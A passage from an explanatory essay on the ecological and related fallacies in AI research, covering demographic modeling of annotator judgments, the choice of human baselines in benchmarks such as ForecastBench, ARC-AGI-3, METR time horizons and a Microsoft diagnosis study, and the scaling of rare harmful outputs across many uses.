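Developers still have to make that decision if they use a richer reward model to train a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this point about training that accounts for diverse preferences but ultimately selects one target. A set of reward models preserves annotators' disagreement only until someone combines the models' scores.

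Personalization avoids having to choose between conflicting preferences when the result affects only the person asking, as with the length of a summary. But many answers also affect other people. If some users want help writing convincing fake reviews and others want chatbots to refuse such requests, giving each user their preferred answer favors the first group, because the reviews will mislead people in both groups.

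## Inferring a person's judgment from the person's group

Researchers can divide people by country, gender or age and model each group instead of averaging everyone together. Unlike personalized reward models, this approach doesn't require data on an individual's own choices. For example, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model with demographic groups built into it will better capture annotators' differing perspectives.

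When a population is divided into groups, the members of each group still differ. Suppose that, in a population with equal numbers of women and men, 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men would call a certain comment toxic. These two figures are more informative than the overall 25 percent. Most women would not call the comment toxic, but anyone who concludes from this that a particular woman wouldn't will be wrong for 30 percent of women. This is the same level error as inferring a citizen's opinion from a national average.

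Dividing people into women and men doesn't change the best guess about any of them, which is still "not toxic." The variance of the judgments is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the difference between women and men accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of it, or 1.3 percent. A survey could easily detect this ten-point gap, but almost all the disagreement is within each group.

### Real groups and random groups

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps predict individual judgments. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans about whether online comments were toxic. They started with a neural network in which all annotators share a language model but each has a separate final layer trained on that person's judgments. They then added a layer for each group between the shared model and the personal layers, so the network could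 learn what members of a group, such as annotators aged 25 to 34, have in common. They did this for gender, age, education and sexual orientation in turn.

Extra layers can improve a network just by adding parameters. To control for this, the researchers also trained a version in which they shuffled annotators among the groups without changing the groups' sizes. The table gives some of the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and here weight toxic and non-toxic judgments equally.

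| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

Real groups did not improve predictions significantly over random groups or no groups for any of the four attributes. But all three versions of the network were also trained on each annotator's own judgments, about 22 per person before the researchers set some aside for testing. The experiment therefore shows that these groups added little to the information from individual judgments, but not how useful they would be for predicting the judgments of people who were not in the training data.

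### Profiles that identify one person

A later experiment also tested predictions for annotators whose ratings the model had not seen in training. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

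For new texts rated by annotators the model had already encountered, the demographic details improved predictions, but the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding the details to the ID number made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never encountered, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Demographics helped only with familiar people because a detailed profile can identify someone. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile works like an ID number, and the model can use it to learn her personal habits. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing annotators with unique profiles to those who shared a common one. The large gains were for the unique profiles, and the common ones showed no consistent gain. If the model had learned how age or education affects judgments, it should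 have done well on the common profiles, for which it had the most people to learn from.

Researchers who want to know whether demographics predict judgments therefore need to test on new people. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, did so by dividing a large set of hate speech ratings into training and test data in 1,400 random ways. Demographics helped most when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which is how often, as a percentage, a model scores a random hateful example above a random harmless one. In one favorable division, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled demographics lowered it slightly. In a less favorable division, AUC was 90.4 with or without demographics. This makes sense because when nearly everyone agrees about a comment,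 group membership has little difference to explain.

### Why group information looks better in averages

Even when demographics do carry information, it may be hard to see in predictions about individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, published in October, divide a judgment of whether a text is offensive into three parts:

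judgment = baseline for the text + shift for the person's demographic profile + personal remainder

Demographics can improve estimates of the baseline and the shift but cannot predict the remainder. If the remainders are independent and each has variance σ², their average over n people has variance σ²/n. The expected squared error in predicting the average judgment of n people is therefore

error in the baseline and shift + σ²/n

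Suppose that σ² is 0.2 and that demographics reduce the other error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total error falls 4 percent, from 0.23 to 0.22. For the average of 80 people, it falls 31 percent, from 0.0325 to 0.0225. The reduction is 0.01 in both cases, but it is a larger share of the total for the average because the personal remainders nearly cancel out.

The results fit this account. Across three datasets and nine models that received the profiles in their prompts, adding demographics raised accuracy about individuals only from 58.7 to 58.9 percent, but it reduced the squared error for group averages from 0.263 to 0.230 and the error for the average of all annotators from 0.191 to 0.132. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in judgments of the same text.

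Some of the improvement in the averages may occur simply because profiles make the model's answers vary. Without profiles, the model receives the same prompt for every annotator, so it will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer each time, and its estimate of the share who find a text offensive will be close to 0 or 1. If the true share is 0.3, an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 0.09. A model that said yes for a random fifth of the profiles would estimate 0.2, with a squared error of 0.01, even though its answers were unrelated to which people object. Shuffled profiles, like those that Cai and Zafarani used, would separate this effect from gains that reflect real differences between the groups.

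When Wang and colleagues had the models reason about how a profile might affect the judgment, the predicted shifts partly matched the groups' actual tendencies to find texts more or less offensive. The models were much worse at predicting how a group would react to a particular text, with accuracy on the direction less than 4 percentage points better than chance.

### What country reveals about similarity to a model

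Country is the most common way of grouping people in research on models' values. At Ghent University, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared it with 15 other characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion. Their data came from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral answered the same questions 20 times each, and the researchers used each model's most common answer. For one person, one model and one question,

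similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and a model chooses 4, the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's alignment score with a model is the average similarity over all the questions that every model answered.

Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance. Country and the 15 characteristics together explained at most 42.8 percent, for Claude Opus 4.7. When they reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar mix of characteristics, the country averages stayed nearly as far apart, so differences in the makeup of the populations explained little of the gaps between countries.

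These shares are large by the standards of survey research, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person. If predictions explain a share R² of the variance, their typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from predicting the overall average for everyone. When R² is 0.428, this factor is 0.76, so knowing someone's country and 15 other facts reduces the typical error by 24 percent. Knowing only the country reduces it by 15 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Mistral Large.

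Statements about a country's average can be far more precise than statements about one person in it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the country averages have a standard deviation of 0.0315. Since country explains 27.8 percent of the variance, people within a country must have a standard deviation of roughly 0.05. The average of 1,600 people, about a typical national sample, then has a margin of error of about 0.0025. The margin for one person from the same country is about 0.1, 40 times as wide.

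Country can still help predict which of two people will score higher. In Hofstede's data, a random person from a country one standard deviation above the average would outscore a random person from a country equally far below it 62 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65 percent for Mistral Large.

However, the score measures how similar a person's answers are to a model's, not what the person believes. If a model chooses 3 on a five-point scale, a person who chooses 1 and a person who chooses 5 both get 0.6, so even a perfect prediction of the score wouldn't reveal which side someone is on. Mistral Large in particular tended to choose middle answers, so its scores partly reflect how extreme people's answers are.

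Each score also averages dozens of answers, which removes much of the inconsistency in a person's responses. This may be one reason country explains more of the variation in these scores than any demographic attribute explained in single judgments about offensive texts. Predictions of one person's answer to one question are likely to be less accurate than the 42.8 percent suggests.

### Why the choice of questions matters

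The share that country explains also depends on the questions. The full set covers topics such as climate change, gay rights, gender equality and trust in the European Parliament. In a subset of 21 questions, based on Schwartz's theory of values, people rate how much they resemble someone who, for example, values tradition or likes adventure. For the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and for Mistral Medium, country alone explained much less on this subset than on the full set, and less than the 15 characteristics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as country still explained far more than the characteristics did.

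Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and news media. Two people who both value fairness can disagree about whether same-sex couples should adopt, and their countries' politicians have been arguing over adoption, not over whether fairness matters.

The share of variance that country explains is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. Suppose that people within a country have a standard deviation of 1 on each of two questions. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first question, about adoption, country explains 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, of the variance. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the second, about adventure, country explains 0.04/1.04, or about 4 percent. People disagree with their compatriots equally on both questions. How well nationality predicts a person's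 values therefore depends on the questions asked, and a share from one questionnaire can't be applied to another.

### Texts by the same author

Some language modeling researchers use "ecological fallacy" for a different mistake. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the assumption that texts by the same person are independent. Developers usually shuffle their training texts, so a model processes two reviews by one customer as if they were unrelated.

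To correct it, they joined each author's texts in date order and trained Llama 3.1 to interpret a text in light of the author's other writing. The extra context helped on most tasks. The model's F1 score for predicting a customer's star rating of a business from a review rose from 70.9 to 74.4. The correlation between bloggers' estimated and actual ages rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Performance did not change significantly at detecting opinions or sentiments in tweets, where the data included few earlier tweets by the same authors.

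A developer who shuffles texts ignores which ones belong together. This is a real mistake, but it differs from the ecological fallacy Robinson described because the developer draws no conclusion about members from their groups. It is closer to pseudoreplication, as when a researcher counts a model's repeated answers as separate participants. The ecological fallacy also involves levels of analysis, since people belong to countries as texts belong to authors, but it comes from relying too much on the higher level rather than leaving it out.

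The remedy can even lead to an ecological fallacy in the usual sense. Judging a text by its author's history is an inference from group to member, if the author's texts are the group and the single text is the member. Soni and colleagues give an example of this going wrong. A customer with a history of long, angry reviews gave a Chinese meal four stars in a delighted review. The model given only this review predicted four stars, while the one also given the history predicted one star.

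### The group as a starting point

The best defense of group information is that it is better than nothing. If all we know about an annotator is that she is a woman, and 30 percent of women call comments like this one toxic, then 0.3 is a sensible probability that she will, provided that she can be treated as a random member of the group. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) accept this, noting that group attributes can serve as "base rates or priors". A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing evidence about the particular case. Using a group's average this way is not a fallacy, because the average is treated as a probability and revised when better evidence is available.

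A standard formula gives the rate at which it should give way. Suppose that we have seen n of a person's judgments on similar comments. Then

estimate = (k × group's rate + number of times the person said "toxic") / (k + n)

where k is the number of personal judgments that the group's rate is worth. It depends on how much the members differ. If the group's average rate is m and the members' own rates have a standard deviation of s, then k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1. For m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, k is about 4. The table applies this value to two people who call three quarters of comments toxic (apart from the first comment), one from a group with a rate of 30 percent and one from a group with a rate of 20 percent.

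| Judgments seen | "Toxic" | Estimate, 30% group | Estimate, 20% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

After four judgments, the person's own record counts as much as the group does. After eight, both people are more likely than not to call the next comment toxic, although few others in their groups would. By then, the gap due to group membership has shrunk from 10 points to about 3. This helps explain why groups added nothing in the 2023 experiment, where the network could learn from roughly 17 judgments per person. With k at 4, the group would get only 4/21, or 19 percent, of the weight after that many judgments.

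The group should get more weight if its members are alike. With a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, k would be 83, and a handful of unusual judgments would probably be chance. If all the members had the same rate, k would be infinite and no personal record should change the estimate. This is the homogeneity condition. The formula also assumes that the person judged a typical mix of comments. We learn little about someone who called six of eight comments toxic if nearly everyone calls those six toxic.

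A few well-chosen judgments can help predict a person's other judgments more than many ordinary ones. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Kanclerz and colleagues, in which models given a few of a person's judgments on highly controversial texts beat models that treated everyone alike. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models between one and eight of a person's earlier choices between chatbot responses. This raised accuracy in predicting the person's other choices by up to 9.9 percentage points. The gains were largest when the examples included the person's spoken explanations, while records of how the person had clicked through the task often made predictions worse.

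When none of a person's own judgments are available, someone still has to choose which group to infer from. The same annotator is a woman, a graduate and a 60-year-old, and each group may have a different rate. Combining the attributes could avoid this choice, but there are soon too few judgments for each combination. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used two genders, eight age ranges, three races and three levels of education, which make 144 combinations, but had an average of only about six judgments per text. They therefore combined no more than two attributes at a time.

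The group's rate also has to come from surveying the group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a member can produce less accurate ratings than naming no group. They compared 23 models' ratings of how offensive comments were with those of real annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling models trained to follow instructions to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but telling these models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. For both groups, the models' ratings ended up further from the group's real ratings than when the prompt mentioned no group. For models without instruction training, naming a group generally brought their ratings closer to the group's.

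Even an accurate group rate is more useful for some texts than for others. Cai and Zafarani built a model that first judges the text alone and then adds a correction for the annotator's demographics:

final score = score from the text + α × demographic correction

The weight α is close to 0 when the text leaves the model little doubt and rises toward 1 as the model becomes less certain. On a set of offensiveness ratings, this weighting raised AUC from 71.6 for the text alone to 75.7, compared with 73.9 when the same language model used demographics for every text. On the larger set of hate speech ratings, the gain was only 0.3 points. Two people with the same profile still get the same correction for the same text, so distinguishing between them requires their own judgments.

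## The average human as a yardstick

A group's average can serve as a first guess about one of its members. Researchers also treat the average as if it were a person and compare AI systems with it. They report a model's score next to a human baseline, meaning the human performance they compare it with, and readers conclude that the model is better or worse than "the average human". But the same people's results can yield several different averages, and a model can score above one and below another.

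### Four averages from one test

Suppose that five people answer five yes-or-no questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Person | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Share who were right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 44% |

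The mean of the individual scores is 44 percent. The median person, who is in the middle when we rank people by score, got 40 percent. We can also pool the answers by majority vote, which treats the group as one respondent. The pooled answers are right on the first three questions, for a score of 60 percent.

A composite combines figures taken separately for each question. If each figure is the share of people who answered correctly, the composite averages 44 percent, the same as the mean individual, because adding up the table by columns or by rows gives the same total. If each figure is the best anyone did on that question, the composite scores 100 percent, although no individual scored above 80.

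A model that answers three of the five questions correctly therefore scores higher than four of the five people and above both the mean and the median. It scores the same as the pooled answer and lower than the best-of-group composite.

### No one is average in everything

In 1835, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet made famous the "average man", a composite with the population's mean height, weight, strength and even tendency to commit crimes. He regarded this figure as a nation's true type and real people as departures from it, much as an astronomer's readings scatter around a star's true position.

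The mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that averages of separate parts may not fit together. For example, averaging the sides of a 3-4-5 right triangle and a 5-12-13 right triangle gives 4, 8 and 9, which don't make a right triangle because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81.

A century later, this mattered to the US Air Force because it was designing equipment and clothing to fit its airmen. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) searched the records of 4,063 airmen for men who were near average on each of ten body measurements. Near average meant within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25 to 30 percent of men on most measurements. Daniels removed the men outside this range on the first measurement, then those outside it on the second, and so on.

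| Measurement | Near average on this one | Left after this step | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

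The last column is calculated from the first, assuming that the measurements are unrelated. In that case, each step would keep the same share of the remaining men as of the whole sample, and the Air Force would have needed about 350,000 men to find one who passed all ten. But body measurements are correlated. Men of average height, for example, also tend to have average sleeve length. More men therefore remained after each step than the last column predicts, although none passed all ten.

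Daniels recommended designing for a range of sizes instead of the average. A doorway as high as the average man makes nearly half of the men stoop, but one 6 feet 1 inch high lets 95 percent walk through upright.

### At or above the median on every task

AI benchmarks often contain many tasks, and a researcher may want a model to match the typical person on each of them. Half of people score at or above the median on any one task, leaving ties aside. If ten tasks are independent, the share who do so on all ten is

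0.5<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent

A model at the human median on each of ten tasks would have an ordinary average score, but only about one person in a thousand could match it on all of them.

Correlation makes such people more common, as it did with the airmen. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of tasks correlates at 0.5, the share rises to 1 in 11, or 9 percent. Each score can be modeled as a skill specific to that task minus one handicap that affects all ten, with the skills and the handicap varying equally. A person is above the median on every task only if the handicap is the smallest of these eleven numbers, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest. With thirty tasks and the same correlation, the share is 1 in 31. It reaches 50 percent only if the correlation is perfect, so that whoever is above the median on one task is above it on all.

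The definition of AGI by human ability factors requires a model to match people in every domain to score 100. Most people would fail that test, so it is far more demanding than the word "average" suggests. It may still be a sensible target for a machine that is supposed to do many people's jobs.

### Why a crowd beats its average member

Pooled answers are also a harder standard than they look, because individual errors can cancel out. Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram object as 70, 90 and 140 kilograms. The mean guess is 100, so the pooled guess has no error. The individual errors are −30, −10 and +40, and the mean of their squares is (900 + 100 + 1,600) / 3, or about 867. A model that guesses 80 has a squared error of 400, which is less than half the average for the three people but still worse than the pooled guess.

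The difference between the two baselines follows from an identity:

average of (g<sub>i</sub> − T)² = (ḡ − T)² + average of (g<sub>i</sub> − ḡ)²

Here g<sub>i</sub> is each person's guess, ḡ is the mean guess and T is the truth. The average individual's squared error equals the group's squared error plus the variance of the guesses. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the mixed terms cancel, as they did for the nine people in three countries.

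The political scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It implies that the squared error of a group's mean guess can never exceed the average squared error of its members' guesses. The group gains a lot only if its members make different mistakes. If the guesses are 130, 140 and 150, the mean guess of 140 has a squared error of 1,600, while the members' average squared error is 1,667. The group is barely better than its members because they are all wrong in the same direction.

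The identity also applies to forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, scored 0.081. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* called such comparisons a bit unfair because they set a single model against the median forecast of a crowd.

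If the superforecasters' probabilities for a typical question had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, their variance would be about 0.02. Averaging their forecasts would then improve their score by 0.02, and the average superforecaster working alone would have scored 0.101, the same as GPT-4.5. The benchmark uses medians, so this calculation is only approximate, but pooling alone could account for the gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5.

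In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between models and superforecasters had probably closed. If the human score is still the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, parity means that one AI system forecasts as well as a group of superforecasters combined, which is more impressive than matching a typical one.

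### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI programs, called bots, assign probabilities to the same future events. It combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

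The individual results look better for people. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The contrast with the team results was sharper in the spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus reported that nine of ten professionals beat every individual bot, even though the professional team led the bot team by only 1.25 points. The best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, so combining several bots closed much of the gap. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because luck can easily misplace someone in a ranking of many individuals. But a company that wants to hire one forecaster or run one bot needs the individual comparison, even though it is noisy.

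Even the team result depends on which average we use. In the spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, so they were ahead on the typical question. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the mean over all questions close to a tie.

The comparison depends on which bots are chosen as well as which people. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, because the weaker bots dragged the median down. The summer result therefore supports only the claim that the ten best bots combined are now hard to distinguish from ten professionals combined. It doesn't prove that the two groups are equal, and it doesn't show how ordinary people compare, since Metaculus chose its professionals for their skill.

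The same performance can look excellent or mediocre depending on the reference group. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3 percent. Among the 54 people who had forecast regularly, it was also 33rd, which is below the middle. Many of the other entrants answered only a few questions, which gave them little chance of a high rank, so the top-3-percent figure reflects participation more than skill.

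### One doctor or a hospital

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compares an AI system with individual doctors. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, presented as interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. For the human baseline, 21 American and British doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, worked alone without search engines or other online sources. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases and were right 19.9 percent of the time on average. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, got about 80 percent of the full set right in one configuration and 85.5 percent in its most accurate one.

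Microsoft published a newer version in *Science* in October 2026, which let some doctors consult textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36 percent with these sources and 22 percent without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83 percent. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, doctors scored 47 percent and the system scored 80 percent.

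The study thus supports the conclusion that MAI-DxO diagnoses such written cases much better than a typical generalist working alone. The 2025 data support the stronger conclusion that none of the 21 doctors did as well as MAI-DxO, since the best scored only 41 percent. The top score is more useful here than the mean, which alone would not show whether a few excellent doctors had matched the system.

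Neither version shows that the system outperforms a hospital, where a generalist would refer a hard case to a specialist. Nori and colleagues say that nobody should expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether the right comparison is an individual or a team. The AI system already resembles a team in one respect, because a single model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses or challenging them. The most accurate configuration combines several such panels. But the panel accounts for little of the gap, because the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, got 78.6 percent without it.

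The same 21 doctors could supply a much higher baseline. About 14 of them attempted each case. If every attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, 96 percent of cases would be solved by at least one doctor, and 80 percent by at least two. The real figures are probably lower, because no doctor would solve the hardest cases. A hospital also couldn't reach these figures just by polling the doctors, since someone would have to recognize the right answer. Still, a researcher trying to show that people can solve these cases could truthfully report a number several times higher than 20 percent.

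### ARC-AGI's human panels

The ARC Prize Foundation uses a baseline of this kind for its ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the initial human evidence for the first version's hidden tasks came from two people, who scored 97 and 98 percent. Their scores show that the tasks are solvable, but a sample of two capable people can't establish how well the average person would do.

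The current version, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a player can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. *VISTA* (2026) describes the human study, which included 486 members of the public without special training. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with a 30-minute cutoff. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that each game was beaten by at least two people, and most by many more, and that the designers removed or revised games that proved too hard. On this basis, it describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans.

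The score also measures efficiency. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the upper of the two middle performances if the number of people is even). *Schema* (2026) explains that credit falls quadratically when a player takes more actions than the baseline, so taking twice as many earns a quarter of the credit.

This baseline can be far from an average player. In a hypothetical level, five of ten people finish, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and the other five give up. The median among those who finished is 40 actions, so that counts as 100 percent. In this example, beating the baseline earns no extra credit.

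| Player | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best three | 20, 30, 40 | 100% each |
| Fourth | 60 | 44% |
| Fifth | 90 | 20% |
| Other five | did not finish | 0% each |
| Mean of all ten | | 36% |

A model that scored 50 percent on this level would reach half of "human level" on the official scale but would be well above the mean person. The baseline was even stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten players. Under that rule, 30 actions would score 100 percent in the example, and the ten people's mean would fall to 29 percent.

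momom2, a forum user who read the whole paper, complains that ARC-AGI-3 defines people as 100 percent without analyzing how many of them solve each game or what the average person would score. That is a fair criticism of calling the baseline "human performance". It matters less for the benchmark's main purpose. To show that some games are within reach of untrained people and beyond a given AI system, it is enough that a few people can learn each one. A model that reaches 100 percent would be as efficient as a typical successful player on every level, and few people may be able to do that across all the games.

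*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also tracks a second reference point, called the best first-run playthrough. It uses the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, even if a different person set each record. This makes it a composite in the sense of the five-question test, and possibly no individual has ever played that well from start to finish. ARC Prize doesn't use it for the official score.

### Measuring tasks in human time

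METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure the tasks instead of setting a score for models to beat. It pays skilled professionals to do software and research tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's results:

P(model succeeds) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon.

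In its 2025 method, METR estimated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. Suppose three professionals finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up. The geometric mean of the three times is 2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). If the other two would have needed 16 and 32 hours, the geometric mean for all five would be 5.3 hours. Leaving out failures therefore makes hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional.

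The choice of professional can matter even more. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as its maintainers, who already knew the code. A 10-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore be only 33 minutes to 2 hours based on maintainers' times.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can handle, where length is the time taken by skilled people who are new to the task and succeed. It doesn't show whether the model has reached human level, because it leaves out how often people fail. A model with a 10-hour horizon fails half of 10-hour tasks. It matches professionals' success rate if they also fail half the time, but is far behind if they nearly always succeed.

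### How well studies describe their humans

These four comparisons at least specify who the humans were, but many others do not. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations against a checklist of good practices. They concluded that most methods were neither rigorous enough nor described well enough to support claims that models outperform people.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. Only one report stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. People could do much worse on a detailed image with ten seconds and a small screen than with ten minutes and a large screen, so readers can't tell what most of these scores mean.

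The people used for comparison also vary widely between benchmarks. *VISTA* tests one AI system on several benchmarks and describes the human baseline for each. For GameWorld, it uses the score of the novice among two computer science graduate students. For AI GameStore, it uses the median score of online participants from a group of 106. For BabyVision, it uses the mean score of 16 adults with university degrees, who all answered every question. A table that labels all three scores "human" would hide these differences in who was tested and how their scores were summarized.

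Small samples add statistical uncertainty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the mean is about 11 points for a sample of two people and 1.5 points for a sample of 100. A model that beats a two-person baseline by 5 points may well score below the population mean.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, addresses several of these problems. It asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and statistics on their performance. Developers can summarize the human scores with the mean or with the measure they use for the model, but have to explain any other choice. Developers who compared a model's average attempt with the best person's would therefore have to explain why, but those who compared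 a model's best attempt with the average person's would not, because the standard accepts a human mean without explanation.

Publishing every participant's score would be better still, because readers could then calculate whichever average they need and the share of people a model outperforms, which is often what they want to know. ARC Prize has gone some way toward this by releasing 342 recordings of people playing its 25 public games, about 14 per game.

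### When the mean is the right comparison

For some decisions, a simple average of individual scores is the right measure. If a patient with a puzzling illness would otherwise see a generalist chosen at random, the patient's chance of a correct diagnosis is the generalists' mean accuracy. The mean also lets us calculate the expected number of correct diagnoses across many patients. If a clinic's cases were like the journal's and its doctors like those in Microsoft's study, replacing 36 percent accuracy with 83 percent would mean 47 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. The accuracy of the median or best doctor would not give that figure, and it doesn't matter that no real doctor is average in every specialty.

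The mean can be the right yardstick even when a model is worse than most people. Suppose ten insurance clerks process equal numbers of claims. Nine of them make one error a month each and the tenth makes 21, so the mean is 3 and the median is 1. A model that would make 2 errors a month with one clerk's workload is worse than nine of the clerks, but replacing all ten with it would reduce total errors from 30 to 20 a month. Someone who compared the model with the median clerk would wrongly conclude that errors would rise.

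The calculation assumes that the model replaces typical workers and that their results add up. If a generalist would have referred the patient to a specialist, the comparison must be with the accuracy of that whole process. The mean is also useful only for deciding whether to replace everyone. An insurance office that had each clerk's record could give the model only the tenth clerk's claims, which would cut the errors to 11.

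## From one system to groups of systems and users

An insurance office can estimate its total errors by multiplying a model's error rate by the number of claims. AI companies make a similar inference when they test a model in single conversations to predict what will happen when it serves millions of users or works in teams of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Inferring a group's behavior from one member's is the atomistic fallacy if they have no grounds for it.

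### Rare failures in many uses

Suppose that a model gives a harmful response once in a million uses, and people use it ten million times. The expected number of harmful responses is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10. Expected counts add up, so this is true whether or not the uses are independent. The chance of at least one harmful response does depend on independence. If the uses are independent, it is

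1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000,000</sup> = 99.995 percent

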